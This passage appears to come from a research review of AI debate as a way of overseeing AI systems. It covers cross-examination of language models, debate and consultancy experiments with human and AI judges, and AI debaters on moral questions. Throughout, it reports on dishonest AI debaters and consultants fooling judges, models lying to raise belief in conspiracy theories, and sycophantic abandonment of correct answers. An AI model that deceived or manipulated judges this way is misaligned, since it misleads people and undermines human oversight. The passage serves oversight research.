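*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early experiment, tested cross-examination on trivia and other factual questions. One language model made a claim. Another, or the same model with different instructions, questioned it, asked follow-ups for up to five turns, and then decided whether the claim was correct. The examiner had no reference material, so it had to rely on its own knowledge and any contradictions it found.

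With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the examiner rejected 84% of the wrong claims on a dataset called PopQA, and 87% of the claims it rejected were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 85.4. The best rival method scored 65.2, but the rivals were weak, since ChatGPT got more than half of these questions wrong and rejecting every claim would have scored about 70.

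Cohen and colleagues stressed the value of follow-up questions. On another dataset, GPT-3's F1 score was 78.0 with follow-ups and 68.3 without them. But the 78.0 came from a majority vote over repeated examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. The repetition may therefore have helped more than the follow-ups did.

The failures are more relevant to moral questions. In a sample that the researchers read closely, about 80% of the examinations that failed to expose a false claim included other false answers. The researchers suggest that the model had sometimes learned a set of errors that agreed with one another. One model said that an octahedron has eight vertices. When questioned, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. The correct numbers are six vertices and four edges. A consistent mistake about what people owe to strangers could survive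 questioning in the same way.

The models are now obsolete, but the differences from OpenAI's set-up matter more. The model under questioning could see its previous answers and had not been trained to defend its claim. A debater trained to win would have a stronger incentive to keep its answers consistent.

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later system meant to write better questions. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and a Sikh guest hands out flyers. A model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items, but then answers that the Sikh guest is the one "giving". The system turns statements from the question and the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether donating items implies giving them. In a test based on 20 starting questions, 45.0% of its follow-ups got top marks from human raters, compared with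 38.3% for the best method using only a language model. The system also failed more often to produce a usable question, 30.0% of the time compared with 6.7%. The raters judged whether a question could expose a contradiction, so the scores don't show how many errors the questions would catch.

### What happens to witnesses in court

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Psychologists have tested this idea by questioning people about events whose details the experimenters already knew.

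In one experiment, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, the children answered four yes-or-no questions about it. Eight months after that, an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong, with questions modelled on court transcripts. When a child remembered trying on handcuffs, for example, the interviewer suggested that someone had told the child to say so.

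*Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reports that 85% of the children changed at least one answer under cross-examination and 33% changed all of them. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as a wrong one, and their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Children aged nine and ten did better but still changed 43% of their correct answers. In a related study, a different interviewer repeated the original questions a week after cross-examination, and the children's accuracy recovered. So the children seem to have given in to the cross-examiner without forgetting what had happened.

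Adults can also give in under cross-examination. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) had a trainee barrister question 22 students about a staged theft they had watched on video about four weeks before. The students changed many of their answers, including correct ones, and the researchers concluded that cross-examination had harmed accuracy.

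Wigmore was partly right about liars. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, coached some of 149 children to lie about whether someone had misbehaved. Among the children who had falsely denied real misbehaviour, more told the truth when cross-examined than when asked the original questions again. But cross-examination also led uncoached children to withdraw true accusations. In an AI debate, cross-examination helps the human judge only if it hurts dishonest debaters more than honest ones.

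An AI debater doesn't fear a courtroom as a child does, and a fresh copy hasn't spent an hour under hostile questioning. But like the children, language models often abandon correct answers under pressure. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without reasons made models drop correct answers to factual questions but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. Earlier research described in *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models often defer to a counterargument in conversation even when they can pick the right answer if they see the two side by side, which looks much like the children's compliance.

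In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) graded 103,939 replies from models under pressure and found that the models backed down on well-anchored facts only 1.3% of the time. On logic puzzles, models adopted a wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. Moral claims are usually hard to refute quickly, so they may be more like the puzzles than the facts. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that on subjective questions, letting models reason step by step tended to make them change their answers more often after a challenge, though some of those changes may have been improvements.

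The 200-character limit on answers could also matter. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), how much a model may write before it answers affects whether it gives in or corrects itself when challenged. 200 characters might be enough for a debater that could think privately first, but the 2020 rules were written for debates between people and don't address private thinking.

An experimenter can put the same question to separate copies of a debater, which no court can do with a witness. The experimenter might ask one copy neutrally whether the surgeon should kill the patient, and ask another a leading version, such as "You don't really think the surgeon should kill him, do you?" If the answers differ, the wording has probably influenced at least one of them, so the human judge should be slow to treat the difference as evidence of a lie. Training on verdicts could also make answers too rigid,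 because a debater that loses whenever it contradicts itself may learn never to concede anything, even when the question has exposed a real mistake.

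## Does debate help people answer questions about a text they cannot read?

Between 2022 and 2024, the main experiments with human judges used short stories to give debaters information the judge lacked, as Irving and colleagues had suggested. Two debaters who have read a story argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who hasn't read it, sees their arguments and the lines they quote, and picks an answer.

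The questions came from *QuALITY*, a dataset built by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They hired 22 writers to read texts of up to 6,000 words, mostly old science fiction stories, and write multiple-choice questions about them. To check each question, five people had 45 seconds each to skim or search the text for the answer, and three or five others read all of it without a time limit. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if most of the careful readers chose the same answer and thought it was clearly the best one. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. About half of these, which most of the hurried readers had got wrong, formed a hard subset. The majority vote of new readers with plenty of time was right on 89.1% of the hard questions. For debates, experimenters cut the four answers to two, the right one and a tempting wrong one.

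### Two experiments in which debate didn't help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers. Each argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters and backed it with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend. The judges were 194 online crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could read the arguments and quotations and search the whole story. For comparison, they answered other questions with the quotations but no arguments, or with the story alone.

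Judges answered more accurately when they were given quotations, but adding arguments didn't help. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The ranking was the same on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 91 judges who answered said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

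Neither side in that experiment responded to the other's arguments, so it left out the part of debate that is supposed to expose a lie. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore paid professional writers to add counter-arguments. One exchange was about the main concern of an alien ship with human passengers. Both answers said the ship wanted to deliver the passengers unharmed, to its masters in the right answer and to bounty hunters in the wrong one. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry about displeasing its masters, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives intact. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is a good reply, but no quotation can prove it, so a judge who couldn't read the story would have to infer it from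 the other side's failure to quote a line about bounty hunters.

The judges in this experiment could read the story, had up to five minutes for each judgment, and could abstain. Parrish and colleagues tried out 32 people and kept the best 16. With quotations alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

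### Experienced debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues reported the first clear success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The human judge could not see the story at all, only the debaters' arguments and quotations, and software marked the quotations as genuine. After each round, the judge could question the debaters, state how likely each answer was to be right, and then end the debate or continue. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

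Judges competed for the best average score. A judge who chose to continue the debate t times and ended with probability p on the right answer scored log₂(p) − 0.05t. After continuing twice, a judge would score −0.42 with 80% on the right answer and −2.42 with 80% on the wrong one. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story. Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the text.

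Human judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Their average scores were −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, while a judge who declared 50% at the outset and stopped would score −1. The averages were this low partly because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Even in debate, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

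The ten-point gap in accuracy was just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was slightly flawed because debates began in February 2023 but the researchers developed the consultancy condition only in June, when some of the participants had changed. Still, their analysis of the mistakes supports the idea that an opponent helps. In 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

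The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated the same quotations. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, so its consultancies were a weaker test.

### Better AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a positive result from AI debaters by making them argue better. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive one. A program marked whether each quotation matched the story word for word. The debates had three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per argument.

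The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test, people who saw only the questions and answers were right 60% of the time. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with only the questions and answers. It reached 92.5% when it could read the story. Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than those who just read the finished debate.

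### Why did the results change?

The table compares the four experiments with human judges. For Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, it uses the largest group of questions.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3% with quotations but no arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations but no arguments |
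| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | 88% | 78% with consultancy |

Michael and colleagues suspected that access to the story was one reason for the difference. A judge who can search the story may learn more from a quick look than from two people arguing about it, and the crowdworkers were already right about two-thirds of the time without help. Judges who can't see the story start from roughly 50%, which leaves much more room for any kind of help to improve their accuracy.

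They also thought open-ended debates kept debaters honest, because an opponent could always answer a lie in the next round. A quarter of their judges' mistakes in debates came from stopping after a single round. But later tests with AI judges give little support to the idea that longer debates help. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and that a weaker judge became less accurate as the debate went on. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two, even though debaters in a one-turn debate never get to rebut each other.

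Verified quotations probably matter more, but they can't explain why the results changed, because the 2022 experiments also used them, and they had already raised accuracy there. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of quotations by giving an AI judge debates with quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. The judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations mostly helped the debater who was wrong. Human judges seem to have used the debates similarly, since 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mainly on the quotations.

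The later successes don't really contradict the earlier failures. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments add nothing to quotations. Michael's team and Khan's team made a different comparison, and both found that two opponents are better than one consultant who may be lying. Neither of these two later teams had human judges decide from the quotations alone. Most of the benefit may have come from having someone on each side look for evidence, and the judges may not have needed much of the arguing.

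### Does persuasiveness lead to truth?

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four AI models with different methods of improving their arguments. They measured persuasiveness by how often an AI judge chose a debater's answer when it argued for both right and wrong answers, which requires no answer key, and gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. Debaters won more often when defending the right answer, and this advantage was bigger for debaters who were more persuasive overall, which seems especially encouraging.

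Suppose a debater's Elo rating is 100 points higher when it defends right answers than when it defends wrong ones. Under the Elo formula, if it debates a copy of itself, the judge should choose the right answer about 64% of the time. If practice makes the debater more persuasive and the difference grows to 200 points, that should rise to about 76%. When Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against its own copy, the judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

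Irving and colleagues hoped for this when they claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the better debaters in this experiment also used more verified quotations, and longer ones. When the story supports one answer better than the other, debaters learn to persuade largely by learning to find the right lines. Khan and colleagues accept that their results depend on evidence the judge can verify. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

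There are other reasons for caution. The debaters became more persuasive by choosing among drafts, which gives them far less opportunity to discover new tricks than long training would. Their developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have handicapped the lying side. The evidence from human judges is also more limited. As expected, people judged less accurately with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were almost equally accurate with both weaker debaters, although the AI judges had given those two very different ratings. People and models are apparently persuaded by somewhat different things.

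### What happens when nothing is hidden?

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate more widely, using only AI judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated nine sets of questions before four judges, ranging from a much weaker model to Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three sets, including one drawn from QuALITY, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the judge had the same information as the debaters.

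Judges were consistently more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues consider that a weak comparison, and a judge answering alone was a stronger baseline. When there was a hidden text, three of the four judges did better with debate than alone, although all four did best when they could read the text. On written questions that had no hidden text, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate than alone. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reported that debate improved accuracy on every task, which is true only in comparison with consultancy.

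Using more persuasive debaters also helped less than Khan and colleagues had found. The side defending the right answer still had an advantage, but it didn't clearly grow as the debaters got better, and the judge's accuracy increased only slightly.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge had not used this information. The other twelve were about questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had won by choosing a convenient interpretation.

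They also tried letting the stronger model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how developers would use debate in training. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at recognizing wrong answers but a little worse at accepting correct ones. Recchia and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 192 people and a model that was right on 75% of the questions. Some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This helped them when the model's own answer was wrong but gave them no overall advantage.

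Newer models have had more success on tasks without hidden information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Leaving out the later rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

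Experiments with human judges have also moved beyond stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used contested claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known science. Judges in both experiments did better with debate than with consultancy.

### How does a moral question differ from a question about a story?

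Kenton and colleagues took one of their question sets from exams in a wide range of subjects. They excluded one subject, business ethics, as Khan and colleagues had, because its questions lack clearly right and wrong answers. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the tests had clear answers but that many real questions are "very gray."

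QuALITY's questions have clear answers because its makers removed the ones that careful readers disagreed on. Some of them involve values. One asks what showed that a space pilot called Si was humble, but the reader only has to choose which of the listed events shows it best. Michael and colleagues told their judges to predict which answer the question's author had marked as correct, but a moral question has no such author. If a moral question is ambiguous, the debaters have to find out what the judge cares about, and Michael and colleagues warn that the debaters could persuade the judge to accept a framing that goes against the judge's own interests.

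Having a single correct answer to each question lets experimenters measure how much debate helps, and it probably also makes debate more helpful. If careful readers agree on an answer, the story usually contains better evidence for it than for the alternative, so the honest debater has better lines to quote. The most similar ethical questions are those with an agreed standard, such as whether a hospital's charter allows a payment to a kidney donor. When people disagree about the standard itself, both sides may have equally good evidence.

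Hidden evidence probably accounts for much of the gain, since debate helped AI judges far less reliably when they could see everything. Moral questions often involve facts the judge doesn't know, such as what happens to people's health after they sell a kidney, and debate could help there in a similar way. But in the debate about adding people to a population, the judge knows every relevant number from the start. Irving told Quanta that researchers need to ask, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In ethics, debaters might know more objections or see more quickly what a principle implies. That would make the task more like Elasky and colleagues' experiment, in which the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. They could measure this because they had the solutions, but nobody can test a moral critic in the same way without first deciding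 which moral answers are wrong.

Moral debates have a partial counterpart to verifiable quotations, the other likely source of the gains. In the debate about the concert hall and the malaria nets, a debater can quote the donor's letter, the law on charitable gifts, or a trial of the nets. A debater can also quote what the judge said earlier about promises, which may be the most useful quotation if the judge's views are inconsistent. These sources can establish what the charity promised and how many lives the nets might save, but not whether saving those lives justifies breaking the promise.

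The judges in the story experiments also had no reason to care which answer was right, beyond their pay or their place on a leaderboard. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. None of the story experiments compared neutral judges with people who already held strong opinions, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on neutrality. Michael and colleagues list strong prior views and ethical disputes among the things they didn't test. Even though their judges had never read the stories, they found that 29% of the wrong verdicts in debates involved a dishonest debater appealing to a judge's mistaken intuition.

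Pooling several judges' verdicts might reduce such mistakes. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's answers to the same question, giving more weight to more confident answers, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to as much as 98%. Judges who share a moral prejudice would probably gain less from pooling.

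## Does debate correct people who already hold a view?

Most people have an opinion about abortion or euthanasia long before a debate starts, whereas hardly anyone has one about a science fiction story they haven't read. On moral questions, then, debate has to change judges' wrong opinions without changing their right ones. Doing the first well doesn't guarantee the second, because a judge who is persuaded by any good speaker will give up right answers as readily as wrong ones.

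Prior beliefs also affect how good an argument seems. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people about eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, then had them rate arguments for those claims. People could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their beliefs could affect a rating more than the argument's quality did. A debater rewarded for winning may therefore gain more by picking the answer the judge already favours than by finding better reasons.

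Arguments from an AI can change people's minds about moral questions. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their verdict on each of two trolley dilemmas after an AI model argued against it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed twenty dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, which argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Their judgments shifted towards the approach they had heard, and the shift was still clear two weeks later. But the experimenters assigned the versions at random, so the shift is not evidence that anyone came closer to a right answer.

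Expertise may not protect people from being swayed by an AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal analysis an AI agent to help them study data and recommend a policy. At four points the specialists had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. They chose the method the agent favoured 86% of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

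A single adviser can also mislead people about facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans talked to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers let the models lie, the models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Debate is supposed to give the truth that advantage by adding an opponent. To test whether it does, experimenters need questions that have known answers and that people already have beliefs about.

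### Opposing views on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. These participants judged whether specific claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks, which someone with great faith in masks could wrongly reject. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judge could question them over three rounds. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session.

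| Human judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Both groups became about seven percentage points more accurate with debate. Mainstream judges ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but for sceptics the difference was only 4.7 points. The smaller difference is not statistically significant according to the paper's text (p = 0.2), but a figure caption seems to give p < 0.01. A simple comparison of the 216 debates and 221 consultancies judged by sceptics gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the text is probably right.

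The sceptics were nearly as accurate as the others before the debates began, so their general outlook on the pandemic evidently had little effect on whether they were right about these claims. The experiment shows that debate can help people with very different outlooks, but it doesn't show that debate can overcome a mistaken outlook.

The comparison with consultancy also has a flaw. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been better at following an argument, which could account for some of debate's advantage.

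### Mistaken beliefs about technology

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing debate on people with a mistaken outlook. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. They first asked each judge a general question about one of them, such as whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly at the speed of sound. They then asked a more specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research into them and then lost interest. People who think supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the second answer, which is wrong. About half the judges started with the wrong general belief.

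The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and each judge saw only one session. In the basic debate experiment, accuracy on the specific question rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Judges who began with the wrong general belief improved most, with accuracy rising from 20.0% to 44.4%. Accuracy among those who began with the right one rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own after correction for the number of tests, and each group had fewer than 50 people. The 24-point gain is large, but it still left judges who began with the wrong belief below the 50% expected from random guessing.

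The judges in the debate experiment also started ten points below those in consultancy, which gave them more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, and with 92 judges in one group and 80 in the other, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Correcting wrong answers and protecting right ones

Average accuracy can rise because more judges give up wrong answers or because fewer give up right ones. Both studies report enough percentages to work out how many judges did each.

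| Experiment | Wrong first answers that judges corrected | Right first answers that judges abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

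Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers than consultancy in either study. It had an advantage because more of the judges who started with the right answer kept it. The samples were small, especially in the second study, but both studies found the same pattern.

The consultancy figures combine two different situations. When Rahman and colleagues had a consultant argue for the truth to judges who were wrong, 75% of the judges switched to the right answer. When the consultant argued for a falsehood to judges who were right, 51% gave up the right answer. An honest adviser with no opponent therefore corrects more people than a debate does, and a dishonest one misleads more. Debate makes sense when people can't tell whether their adviser is honest, which is nearly always the case on moral questions.

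The evidence is less encouraging on whether debate can free people from their prejudices. Judges who are confident and wrong should be the hardest to correct. Among judges who were at least 70% sure of a wrong answer about COVID-19, a third changed their minds after debate and 42% did after consultancy, though the difference was not statistically significant. Many people are at least 70% sure of their moral views.

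Debate gave judges a better sense of how likely they were to be right. Rahman's team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would give 0.25. Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231, but consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, judges' average confidence also rose from 57% to 73%, although they became no more accurate.

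### Voting and talking it over

Several judges might do better than one, because one judge's prior belief can spoil a verdict. To test this, Carro's team sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three and counted their answers as votes. Everyone in a group had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Individually, the same people had improved by about 13 points, so majority voting added about six more.

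In most of the groups that reached the right answer, most members had started with the right general belief. With equal votes, groups that started this way chose the right answer 66.7% of the time before the debate and 83.3% after it. Groups in which most members started with the wrong belief went from 19.4% to 41.7%, so they still usually chose the wrong answer. This fits the jury theorem, under which majorities magnify whatever tendency their members have. On a moral question, nobody could sort the groups this way to find out which majorities to trust.

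Discussing a debate afterwards didn't significantly improve people's accuracy, but they became more confident. In one experiment, 127 people judged a debate and then talked about it online in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it, and 62.2% after the discussion, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71% during the discussion. In another experiment, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant, and their confidence rose again.

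Unlike people solving a logic puzzle together, the participants had no way to show one another who was right. They had no expertise and weren't allowed to look anything up, so someone who correctly remembered that Concorde carried passengers could only repeat it. People discussing whether a promise to a dead donor still binds a charity would be in much the same position, and might also become more confident without learning anything.

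### AI models as judges

The two studies differ on how well AI models can stand in for human judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant and told it to judge as that person would. When the debaters knew these details, GPT-4o with a role was right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a role.

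Carro and colleagues got mixed results. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Three small open models also did worse, including Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told models to adopt the wrong general belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%.

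These models probably knew most of the facts already, since they scored high without an assigned belief. A model that stuck to its wrong answer may have been following instructions. The instructions were also hard to reconcile, because the model had to answer authentically from the assigned point of view but revise that view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model given these instructions is a poor imitation of a person who sincerely believes something false, so the results are better evidence about using AI models as judges than about people's stubbornness.

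When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they were judging, a judge who disagreed with the other two switched sides 25.8% of the time if it was right, but only 17.7% of the time if it was wrong. In panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, judges in the minority switched more often when they were wrong. Discussion significantly improved accuracy only in diverse panels of seven, where it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

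### Would the same happen with a moral view?

Some of this should carry over to moral questions. Sceptics and mainstream believers both became more accurate on a subject that had divided them, so a firm outlook didn't stop people from listening to the other side. Debate could presumably also correct the factual beliefs behind a moral view, such as what happens to people's health after they sell a kidney. If it also stops a clever speaker from talking people out of true beliefs, it would protect the facts their moral reasoning relies on.

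However, the debaters in both studies argued about questions that evidence can settle. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reliable sources for the true answer and misinformation for the false one. They easily found plenty of reliable sources but often had to search untrustworthy websites for the misinformation. The judges couldn't read the sources, but the honest debater still had better material, as in the story experiments. Neither side has that advantage in a debate about whether adding happy people ever makes the world worse.

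Debate may also correct one belief without changing related ones. Carro and colleagues tested this by having 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. After the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, judges had to say whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges answered the first question correctly 50.6% of the time before the debate, and the new question correctly 58.4% of the time after it.

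The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because the final score was almost the same as when judges answered the question they had seen debated. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction), and the comparison between the two final scores was too imprecise to rule out a difference of 13 points or more in either direction. The questions before and after the debate also differed, so one may have been easier. Anyone who learns that supersonic airliners existed has most of what they need to answer the second question, so transfer should have been easier here than from a moral principle to its many applications, which are seldom so closely connected.

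Larger studies of fact-checking suggest that people often accept a correction without changing the related attitude. Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, gave Americans an article debunking false claims of fraud in Arizona's 2022 election for governor. Readers became less likely to believe those claims, but their confidence in American elections and their beliefs about how common fraud is didn't measurably change. Porter, Velez and Wood (2023), in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, found that corrections made 10,600 people's beliefs about vaccines more accurate but had no detectable effect on their attitudes to vaccines or their willingness to be vaccinated.

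Facts do sometimes change attitudes, but it is hard to predict which facts will. Carey and colleagues describe an experiment by Thorson and Abdelaaty in which people became more supportive of refugees after learning what refugee policy says, but not after learning about the policy's outcomes.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, looked more directly at controversial issues, using debates that an AI model wrote for several characters. According to Carro's team, people who read these debates changed their beliefs no more than people who got the information in a more conventional, search-style format, although the debates gave some protection to readers with a strong tendency towards bias. This could be disappointing or reassuring, because when no answer is known, a judge who keeps the same view may be stubborn or may have been right all along.

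Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their experiments because, they write, a change in someone's opinion wouldn't show that the person's judgment had improved, and so wouldn't show that it had become a better signal for training AI systems. They plan to study such questions separately, with measures such as bias and fairness.

An experiment could start from the factual beliefs people give as reasons for their views. Before a debate on kidney sales, judges could say what they believe about sellers' health and how their verdict would change if that belief turned out to be wrong. If the debate then corrected a judge's belief, the experimenters could check whether the verdict changed as the judge had predicted. A judge who opposed the sales because of the health risks might accept that the risks are small but oppose the sales just as firmly because of the pressure on poor people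 to sell. The judge might have found a better reason, or might never have cared much about the first one. The experimenters could ask what would change the judge's mind now and run another debate on that.

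## What happens when AI systems debate moral questions?

In a moral debate between AI systems, experimenters can record which side each debater chooses, who wins, and how much the verdict depends on the arguments, although nobody can mark the verdict right or wrong. The main study of this kind is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which used an AI judge throughout.

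Of their 300 questions, 200 were short scenarios from a dataset called MoralChoice, 50 came from cognitive science papers, and 50 were contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Another question was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. To find out what each model believed, the researchers asked it every question five times and took its most common answer. They told the models to take a clear stance in at most 50 words and not to remain neutral. The researchers then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which none of the four models changed its answer.

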